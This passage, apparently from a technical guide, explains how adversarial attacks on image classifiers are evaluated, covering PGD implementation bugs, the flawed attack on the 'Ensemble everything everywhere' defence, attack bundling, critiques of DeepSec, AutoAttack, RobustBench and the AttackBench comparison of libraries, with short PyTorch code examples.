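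*Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the same lab's PyTorch library, SecML-Torch, compares two versions of PGD on a k-WTA network. Both took 100 steps of 0.005 from the original image, at a budget of 8/255. Foolbox's version fooled the network on none of five images. SecML-Torch's own version, which keeps the best point, fooled it on two, and adding gradient averaging raised that to four. Five images are far too few to measure the effect, and the two versions may differ in other ways. Although the lab is aware of the problem, SecML-Torch still uses Foolbox's version when a user doesn't choose an implementation, according to its *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*.

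Hidden successes also occurred outside image classification. Pintor and colleagues attacked MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, using 100 malicious programs it had initially flagged. It still detected 26% of them after the attack. In 12% of cases, the attack had found a version that evaded detection but did not return it. Returning those versions would have lowered the detection rate to at most 14%.

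The error did not affect results where the loss was smooth. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, PGD with 100 steps left 48% robust accuracy, and the error hid no successful attacks. Of the nine image classifiers in the main comparison, only k-WTA and a defence with random inputs showed the problem under their original attacks. Pintor and colleagues want researchers to re-evaluate every defence once the libraries have fixed their code. Their results suggest starting with defences that make the loss noisy.

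Guo and colleagues' random-input defence applies a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it. In its original evaluation, the model still classified 32 of 100 images correctly after the attack, yet the attack had hidden successes on 33%. If the model's outputs were fixed, hidden successes could not outnumber correctly classified images, because every hidden success is an image that the model gets right at the end. The model probably answered differently when it saw the same image again.

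The corrected loop can record false successes when the model is random. Suppose the model errs on some image one time in ten, whatever the attack does. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an error occurs, the code saves that step's point as a success, even though the model usually gets it right. The evaluator therefore has to run the model on the saved point several more times and report how often it errs.

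### Twenty rounds that each moved the bound

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence in 2024. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues describe it as a combination of three ideas.

- The model receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and other random changes.
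- Several layers inside the network each make their own prediction, not only the last one.
- A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's favourite class gets zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest score any layer gives it is zero. The final score of a class is its third-highest value across the layers, so one or two layers that the attack has fooled cannot decide the outcome.

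Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at the usual budget of 8/255 and without adversarial training. The defence had also withstood AutoAttack. Large changes optimised to make the model predict a particular class looked like that class to people too, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

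The first version of the attack paper, by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, reported that the defence had almost no robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this result to a bug. He read the attackers' code after his own implementation of the attack, which tracked the size of every change, gave different results.

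Their attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting where the previous one stopped. With the `pgd` function above, and leaving out its random start, the mistake amounts to this:

```python
x_adv = x
for _ in range(20):
    x_adv = pgd(model, x_adv, y, eps, alpha, steps)
```

The function uses its second argument as the starting point and as the centre of the allowed region. In the second round that argument is the output of the first, so the region moves with the image. A pixel that starts at 100 on the 255-step scale can reach 108 in the first round and 116 in the second. Each round's projection is correct, so a test of the `pgd` function by itself would pass. The fix is to pass the original image separately and measure every change from it.

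When Fort ran the code, the largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The change can reach 160/255 after twenty rounds, and one image from the attackers' code had changed by 83/255. From the sixteenth round, the allowed change exceeds half the pixel range. No classifier can beat guessing under changes that large, so a score near zero is not evidence against the defence.

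The same thing can happen with library code. PGD in Torchattacks measures the change from the images the user passes in, so feeding the output of one run into a second doubles the budget.

Zhang confirmed the bug by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. The revised paper opens with a correction, thanks Fort for finding the bug, and adds results from a separate evaluation by Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. It says the changes were ten times too large, while Fort says up to twenty times. Ten times is consistent with the 83/255 image, and twenty times is the maximum after all 20 rounds.

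### The corrected figures

For the revised paper, Zhang and colleagues trained their own models with the defence's public code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. They repeated each measurement ten times because the defence is randomised. They also attacked images that the model initially misclassified, since it might classify them correctly on another draw. The table gives the mean robust accuracy. Each of the three rows after plain PGD builds on the attack in the row above it.

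| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With gradients from a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, adjusted steps and the CW loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a version of Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

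The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax during the search, because CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The attack finds its images on a copy of the model that takes a simple average of the layers' predictions, then tests them on the real defence.

With 100 images, the sampling error at a score of 11% is about three points, so the gaps between the best attacks could be due to chance, but the fall from 61.8% to about 11% is far too large for that. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so the defence's remaining robustness there has almost no value. On CIFAR-100 such a classifier would score only 1%, and the defence's score of about 14% is clearly better. The first version's near-zero figure was wrong, but its conclusion that the defence falls far short of its claims is still correct.

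Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with attacks that stayed within the 8/255 bound, but he tested a different model from the one Zhang and colleagues attacked. His model used predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, whereas the first version of the attack paper used a smaller demonstration model from a public notebook. The revised version also used models from the public training code, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger ones.

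The two figures don't contradict each other, because each is an upper bound for a different model. The higher figure may come from a stronger model or a weaker attack, and Fort's note gives neither the attack's settings nor the number of test images. Running the revised attack on the 54-layer model would show which. Even if the higher figure held up, it would be less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

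Fort also questions whether all of these successes should count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. If a change of 8/255 alters what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not an error. But two images and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues report that only some of their changes resemble the new class.

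### A check on the saved images

Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and score them with a separate script, which uses the original defence and the original test data. For an L-infinity budget, such a script can be short:

```python
x, y = load_test_images()            # from the dataset
x_adv = torch.load("x_adv.pt")       # from the attack

size = (x_adv - x).abs().flatten(1).max(dim=1).values
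in_range = ((x_adv >= 0) & (x_adv <= 1)).flatten(1).all(dim=1)
valid = (size <= eps + 1e-6) & in_range

with torch.no_grad():
    wrong_before = model(x).argmax(dim=1) != y
    wrong_after = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) != y

broken = wrong_before | (wrong_after & valid)
robust_accuracy = 1 - broken.float().mean().item()
```

The script has to load `x` from the dataset because the attack's own variables may already hold altered images. The tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic and is about a four-thousandth of one brightness step. `model` is the complete defence in evaluation mode, including any normalisation. An altered image that exceeds the budget doesn't count as a success, but an image that the model mislabels before any alteration still counts against the model. If the defence uses randomness, the evaluator should repeat the last five lines several times. The evaluator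 should store the images as floating-point numbers, because saving them in an ordinary image file rounds every pixel to a whole brightness step and may undo the attack.

Only the images an attack returns have to satisfy the bound. The version of Auto-PGD in the revised paper searches within 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations and within 2ε for the next 30%, then shrinks the changes to ε for the rest. Code that saves the best point of such a search, instead of returning the last one, must ignore points outside ε, or it can return images that break the bound.

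The script cannot recover adversarial examples that the attack found but did not save. To detect them, the evaluator has to record the model's prediction at every step and count the images that fooled it at least once, as Pintor and colleagues' indicator does to detect hidden successes. If that count is higher than the number of successes among the saved images, either the attack is discarding adversarial examples or the model is randomized.

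## How several attacks are combined into one figure

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and each fools the model on a different set of images. The method they use to combine the results into a single robust accuracy can change that figure by tens of percentage points.

### The worst case for each image

Many papers list a model's error rate under each attack and treat several low rates as a sign of strength. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an invented example with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The defence seems to withstand two of the three, but an attacker would use the third. Other papers report only the highest error rate, here 99%, which is better but still assumes that the attacker has to use the same attack on every image.

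Suppose a model labels 100 test images correctly, and each of three attacks fools it on 30 of them, with no image in common.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 31–60 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 61–90 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 91–100 | right | right | right | right |
| Error rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

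Suppose three attacks each fool a model on a different 30 of 100 test images. An attacker who tries all three on each image and keeps whichever works fools the model on 90 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 10%. Using only the highest single error rate, 30%, would suggest a robust accuracy of 70%. If the attacks had all fooled the model on the same 30 images, both methods would give 70%. The separate error rates are the same in either case, so the combined figure can't be calculated from them.

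The gap can be larger still. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each break one different image, every attack has an error rate of $1/n$, while the combined rate is 100%. Goodfellow called the image-by-image method attack bundling and added it to CleverHans. Restarts are a simple case of it, since each restart counts as one more attack. A bundled evaluation needs little code:

```python
robust = model(x).argmax(dim=1) == y
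for attack in attacks:
    left = robust.nonzero().flatten()
    if len(left) == 0:
        break
    x_adv = attack(model, x[left], y[left])
    robust[left] = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) == y[left]
robust_accuracy = robust.float().mean().item()
```

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves computing time. For a deterministic model, the order of the attacks barely affects the final score, but it affects how strong each attack looks. The last attack gets only the hardest images, so it may be strong even if it lowers accuracy only slightly. All the attacks must use the same norm and budget, or the combined score won't describe a single attacker.

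Bundling assumes the attacker can try several attacks before committing to one. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private, but one who sees the image only moments before acting may not have time. Evaluators still need the bundled figure, because a robustness claim is supposed to hold against every attacker within the budget.

Goodfellow tried the method on an MNIST model, combining a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack, and random noise. The combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Adding restarts helped more.

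### DeepSec and the average over attacks

DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, averaged results over attacks. They had rewritten many common attacks and defences to fit one interface and compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) argued that most of the results were wrong or misleading. His five main objections concerned the averaging, the target of the attacks, the attack code, the statistics and the conclusions.

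Averaging error rates across attacks can make a broken defence look mediocre. In an example from Goodfellow, three hypothetical attacks have a mean error rate of 38%. Adding two useless attacks with error rates of 1% would lower the mean to 23%, although the model would be just as easy to fool. DeepSec also averaged across norms. Carlini explained that a score of 60% means an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick the L-infinity norm half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5% of the time, then pick a random attack for that norm. On CIFAR-10, the highest average went to a defence that published attacks had already shown to be weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

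Ling and colleagues had also made their adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested them on the defended ones. They called this a white-box evaluation, in which the attacker knows the model fully, but it measures only whether changes made for one network also fool another. The JPEG defence looked strong because it was tested this way.

The attack code itself was weak. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Ling and colleagues reported these success rates:

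| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66%, Carlini's own code on the same model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, CleverHans |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100%, earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier published work |

The JSMA row uses a limit on the number of changed pixels instead of the 0.3 budget. The comparisons for BIM and PGD come from other experiments, so they are less direct than the one for FGSM. But one of DeepSec's own results points to the same conclusion. An MNIST attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2, although every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

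Carlini's fourth objection was that Ling and colleagues gave no error bars. When Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If a second attack varied as much, the difference between single runs of the two would have a standard deviation of nearly ten points, so many of the gaps in DeepSec's results could be chance. But this variation is too small to explain the gap between about 33% and 66%.

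Another comparison used different denominators. DeepSec reported a 39% success rate against adversarial training for LLC, a single-step attack, and 16.3% for ILLC, its stronger iterative version. LLC's rate was a share of the 134 images that had fooled the undefended model, while ILLC's was a share of all 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

Carlini's last objection was to the conclusions. Ling and colleagues wrote that all the defences were more or less effective, but stronger attacks had already reduced most of them to 0% robust accuracy. They also ranked a weak form of adversarial training above PGD adversarial training. Carlini found that they had trained the PGD version for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the 83 it needs, with too small a network and the wrong loss.

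Carlini checked four of DEEPSEC's attacks and one of its defences and found a significant flaw in each. The rest of the platform may be better, but that isn't a safe assumption. CleverHans already had correct versions of everything he checked, and Ling and colleagues hadn't compared their code with it. According to Ecosyste.ms' index entry, *DEEPSEC*, the code was last changed on 21 May 2019 and had 15 open issues in August 2024.

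### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators could combine strong attacks without choosing settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

| Order | Attack | What it looks for | Most work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | any wrong label within the budget | 100 iterations |
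| 2 | Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | one of nine chosen wrong labels within the budget | 900 iterations |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | the smallest change that gives one of nine chosen labels | 900 iterations |
| 4 | Square Attack | any wrong label within the budget, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Weak models are quick to test because the first attack breaks most images and the later attacks run only on the rest. An image that survives all four takes up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries.

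The nine target labels are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so all of them are targeted, but ImageNet has 999. Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks after comparing them with untargeted attacks with five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR version was stronger on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 points.

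FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is an earlier attack of Croce and Hein's. It is a minimum-norm attack, so AutoAttack checks whether the change it finds fits within ε. Like the Brendel and Bethge attack, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, but it can start from the original image. Let $g(x)=z_t(x)-z_y(x)$ be the target's logit minus the true label's. The boundary is where $g$ is zero, and the flat approximation around the current image $x$ consists of the points $x'$ with

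$$g(x)+\nabla g(x)^\top(x'-x)=0$$

In the L-infinity norm, the distance from $x$ to this surface is $|g(x)|/\|\nabla g(x)\|_1$, where the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes of all the pixels. If the true label leads by 2 and the slopes add up to 100, every pixel has to move by 0.02, or about 5/255. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both numbers by 100 and leaves the distance at 0.02, so large logits don't stop FAB as they stop attacks that use the cross-entropy loss.

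1. Compute the flat approximation at the current image.
2. Find the point on it nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original, keeping pixels valid.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, with at least nine tenths of the weight on the first, and go slightly past the boundary.
4. If the model now errs, save the image if it is the closest to the original so far, and move a tenth of the way back towards the original.

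Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses only the model's scores. For the L-infinity norm, it starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε or −ε to the image. It then picks a random square and sets the change there to +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each colour. It keeps the new square only if the true label's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

### What AutoAttack did to published results

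Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, mostly at the perturbation budgets their designers had used. They measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The largest was for an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues, from 64.25% to zero. Some published figures came from a subset of the test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

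The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% as published. They had evaluated it with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image.

The results for individual attacks show what each one adds. The table gives robust accuracy for three CIFAR-10 models: the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, a defence by Wang and Zhang, and the k-WTA network of Xiao and colleagues.

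| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao (k-WTA) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

DeepSec's method of averaging accuracy over attacks would have ranked the first two models in the wrong order. Averaged over the four attacks, the model from Mądry and colleagues scores 46.7% and the one from Wang and Zhang scores 48.8%. If an image counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, they score 44.0% and 26.9%.

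In practice, strong attacks overlap far more than in the example of 30 different images each. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the combined figure was never more than 2.2 points below the best single attack, and for 20 of them it was within half a point. Using several attacks mainly protects against one that fails completely. On one model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave an accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did. Square Attack was up to 70 points off, and FAB up to 59. FAB broke no images on the k-WTA network. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points off, and on its own it gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for 45 of the 49 models.

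Square Attack beat the published figure on only 17 models, but these included all nine MNIST models, and on eight of those nine it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks. Without it, AutoAttack would have overestimated the robustness of MNIST defences.

The combined figure can still overstate robustness. AutoAttack left the k-WTA network with 18.5% robust accuracy, about twice what remained after Pintor and colleagues' adapted PGD attack. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test for new defences.

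The name AutoAttack doesn't fully specify the settings. The AutoAttack paper's introduction mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack, but its experiments use nine targets and no restarts for cross-entropy. The introduction also mentions two models that AutoAttack failed to improve on, while the experiments show one. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) later replaced the hand-picked combination with an automatic search over the same components.

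### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank models publicly. It has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 budget for CIFAR is 0.5. By 2021 the organisers had evaluated more than 120 models and offered over 80 of them for download through one interface. Attack developers can therefore test on many robust models. Earlier work often used only two per dataset and risked tuning attacks to those models.

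A model has to meet three conditions.

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This rules out defences that round the pixels.
- Its output is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same label.
- It does not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

Croce and colleagues argued that defences that break these rules usually make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They preferred a reliable ranking of fewer models to an open one with inflated scores, and said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test appeared for the excluded defences.

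The leaderboard's organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than relying on figures from a model's designers. They also accept results from other attacks, and if one gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column as the best known value. The top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, for example, scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% once the organisers added its designers' own attack, a difference of two images in 10,000.

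AutoAttack also flags an evaluation as suspect if Square Attack, which runs last, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores and should rarely succeed where gradient-based attacks have failed, so a larger drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The organisers then run further attacks designed for the model and invite others to do the same. A flag doesn't prove gradient masking, since Square Attack also did best on most of the MNIST models, including one with mathematically proven robustness.

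*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time had 71.1% robust accuracy and 93.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy had risen slowly, by between four and five points in about three years, since the 2021 leader also used extra training data.

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness, but notes that it includes no normally trained models for comparison. A reader can see that the 2024 leader mislabels about 7% of unaltered images, but not how many a normally trained network of the same design would mislabel. *VanillaBench* adds those baselines and finds that newer robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images than early ones did, although the loss is still substantial, particularly on CIFAR-100.

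### Defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably

Croce and Hein tested randomised defences with a modified AutoAttack. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients before each step, and Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 queries. They left out FAB because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification. In all nine tests on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was lower than published, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. One model had a published robust accuracy of 47.6% but scored 9.9% in their test.

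Despite these results, AutoAttack can fail on randomised models, as Boytsov and colleagues showed with a simple example. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier, froze the classifier, and gave the denoiser at most one epoch of adversarial training at a very low learning rate. The denoiser hardly changed the image, was fully differentiable, and had a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow, so the design had no obvious source of gradient masking.

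On 500 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 with this front end kept 88% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, and 75% under the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Square Attack, which is also part of standard AutoAttack, reduced accuracy to 1%, so a standard run would have shown that this model was not robust. When Boytsov and colleagues computed the gradient as if the front end weren't there (a form of BPDA), PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

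They then trained three such models and picked one at random for every query. Score changes could now come from switching models, so Square Attack could no longer identify which changes to the image helped, and it left 74% accuracy. PGD with the modified gradient still left only 3%. In the most extreme case, they first trained the classifiers adversarially at a budget of 2/255. AutoAttack's averaged gradient attacks followed by Square Attack left 90.8% robust accuracy, nearly 20 points above the best RobustBench entry. Adversarial images made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

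AutoAttack failed when the ensemble combined randomness, which weakens Square Attack, with masked gradients, which weaken the other attacks. Randomness alone was not the cause. On an ensemble of three different network designs without front ends, also trained at 2/255, AutoAttack left 29% accuracy, about the same as the average of its members under PGD. Plain PGD left 64% on the random ensemble, so averaging the gradient helped.

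The software makes this failure easy to miss. When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests its version for randomised models. Boytsov and colleagues overlooked this warning at first. The suggested version uses only Auto-PGD with averaged gradients, so it can't run the check that compares Square Attack with the gradient-based attacks. Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square Attack by hand. RobustBench would have refused the ensemble because it is random, but a researcher could still publish an AutoAttack score for it elsewhere.

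Defences that adapt at test time cause a different problem because they run an optimisation loop for each image, for instance to clean it up before classifying it. To get a correct gradient, the attack has to differentiate through every step of that loop. If the loop has 20 steps, one run of Auto-PGD with 100 iterations has to differentiate through 2,000 steps, storing each iteration's intermediate results in memory until its backward pass. Evaluators may be tempted to leave the loop out of the attack, as the designers of the JPEG defence left out the compression. Croce and colleagues say that such defences usually need attacks with several hand-made losses, which is why RobustBench excludes them.

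## Comparing implementations of the same attack

Most libraries have their own PGD, and several have their own Auto-PGD, so an evaluator who combines several attacks has to decide whose code to run. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, measures how much that decision matters. Cinà and colleagues saw three faults in earlier comparisons of attacks. Researchers tested new attacks on different models and with different measures, ran reimplementations of older attacks without checking them against the original code, and gave some attacks far more computation than others.

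### Running every attack under one limit

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the model and leaves the attack's code unchanged. The attack calls the wrapper as if it were the model.

1. Compute a hash of the image, a short code that identifies it, so that results from different runs match up even if the images arrive in a different order.
2. Run the attack, counting every forward pass and every backward pass that it makes on this image.
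3. Stop the attack if the total exceeds 2,000 passes.
4. Take the smallest change that fooled the model at any point in the run, and record its size as the image's distance.

Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 passes in total, counting both forward and backward passes, so an attack that makes one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. They limited passes instead of steps because some attacks use extra passes for restarts or for finding good settings.

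Step 4 corrects the last-point error that Pintor and colleagues found in all four main libraries. This makes the comparison of search algorithms fair, but it can overstate how well the libraries perform. If PGD finds an adversarial example and then moves to a point that is not adversarial, the benchmark counts a success, although the library would return only the final point to a user.

For a fixed-budget attack, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, because the attack itself does not minimize the change. For the L-infinity norm, the search starts at 1/255, then doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tests the midpoint. Suppose an attack can fool the model on some image at 6/255 but not below. The search fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, succeeds at 8/255, and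 then narrows the gap between 4/255 and 8/255. The 2,000 passes are split across ten tries, so PGD gets about 100 steps per try.

The attacks run with their default settings, apart from the number of steps. Cinà and colleagues also had to shorten the C&W attack, because most versions take 10,000 steps and repeat them to find the constant $c$, far more than the limit allows.

### The optimality score

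The distances give robust accuracy at every budget, $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ for attack $a$, as a curve that falls while the budget grows. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner, so the area under it is smaller:

$$A_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

This area equals the average distance over all test images, if images that the model misclassifies before the attack count as 0 and distances above $\varepsilon_0$ count as $\varepsilon_0$.

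Nobody knows the true smallest distances, so the benchmark builds a reference, $a^*$, from its own results. For each image, the reference takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. The upper limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the reference fools the model on every image. The local optimality of attack $a$ on one model is then

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{a^*}}$$

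where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The product $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is the area of a box, and it is what an attack would score if it never fooled the model within $\varepsilon_0$.

If a model has 90% accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, the box has an area of 0.09. If the reference has an area of 0.03 and the attack 0.045, the attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.045) / (0.09 − 0.03), or 0.75. The attack's average change was 1.5 times as large as the reference's. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples scores 0.

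The formula printed in the AAAI paper mistakenly uses the robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ instead of the accuracy on unaltered images, though the surrounding text defines the box correctly. The reference's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ is zero by definition, so the box would have zero area. The attack in the example would then score 0.045 / 0.03, or 1.5, and weaker attacks would score higher.

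Global optimality is the plain average of the local scores over $M$ models:

$$\bar\xi_a=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_{a,m}$$

The paper gives both scores as percentages. Averaging over models makes it harder for an attack tuned to one network to rank high.

### What the benchmark tested

Cinà and colleagues collected implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, torchattacks, AdvLib and DeepRobust. They added the inventors' own code where they could get it, for a total of 102 implementations. This total counts each norm separately (6 for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L-infinity), so one library's Auto-PGD can be counted several times.

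The comparison ran attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set against five models and on 5,000 random images against four ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models were an undefended network, a model with provable robustness, two adversarially trained models, and the k-WTA network, included to test how masked gradients affect the attacks. The ImageNet models were an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

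Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but the counts in their paper add up to 650. They ran 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, for 510 experiments. For ImageNet, they dropped implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 and ran 35 on four models, for 140 more. They do not account for the remaining 165.

### Which attacks ranked highest

For the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the ordinary version 97.5%, followed by Foolbox's BIM at 94.6% and AdvLib's PGD at 93.2%. For L2, DDN scored highest, with 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that controls the direction and length of the change separately. For L0, σ-zero led, scoring 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against 85.3% for the second-best attack. PDPGD and Auto-PGD shared the lead for L1.

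No attack reached 100%, which supports combining attacks. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size, which fits Croce and Hein's diagnosis of ordinary PGD.

The ranking also shows differences in speed that pass counts don't capture. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's BIM and AdvLib's PGD made almost the same number of passes, but Foolbox took 692 seconds and AdvLib took 282. One likely reason is that only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks accept a different budget for each image in a batch. The search for the smallest budget needs this because an attack can succeed on some images and fail on others at the same budget.

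### How far the libraries agree

The table gives global optimality in percent on the five CIFAR-10 models. Some values come directly from the benchmark's rankings, and the others are averages of its scores for the individual models. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

| Attack and norm | Foolbox | ART | torchattacks | AdvLib | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity | 62.9 | 62.9 | 62.9 | – | – |
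| PGD, L-infinity | 91.2 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, L2 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 54.7 | – |
| BIM, L2 | 88.3 | 22.6 | – | – | – |
| C&W, L2 | 78.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 81.8 | – |
| FMN, L-infinity | 90.4 | – | – | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| FMN, L2 | 53.9 | – | – | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| Auto-PGD, L-infinity | – | 77.5 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 97.5 |
| Auto-PGD, L1 | – | 25.6 | – | 80.8 | 90.9 |

The libraries agree exactly on FGSM, which has one step and almost nothing to configure. For PGD under the L-infinity norm, the most common test, the best and worst versions differ by five points. The choice of library is therefore unlikely to mislead a researcher who runs PGD with enough steps, though the benchmark uses about 100 steps per attempt, more than Foolbox or torchattacks runs by default.

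Other comparisons show larger gaps, and no library does best in all of them. AdvLib, which otherwise does well, has the weakest PGD under L2. FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its perturbation budget as it runs, gives the same result in three implementations under L-infinity, but under L2 Foolbox's version falls about 36 points behind. That version still fooled the models every time, but with larger perturbations than necessary.

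Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary inwards from an image that the model already mislabels, ranked near the bottom, scoring 30.9% for L2 and 32% for L-infinity. The paper gives 38% for L1, the same as the attack's success rate, but the scores for the individual models average about 24%, so the 38% looks like a copying error.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the algorithm works. On the undefended network, the L2 version made about 630 forward passes per image and no backward passes, although it needs a gradient for every step along the boundary. It succeeded on 5.4% of the images, barely more than the share the network mislabels without an attack. The attack did start on one of the adversarially trained models, where it scored 78.5% for L2 and 90.7% for L-infinity. Foolbox's default method for finding a starting image most likely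 failed on the other models.

### Crashes, defaults and the pass limit

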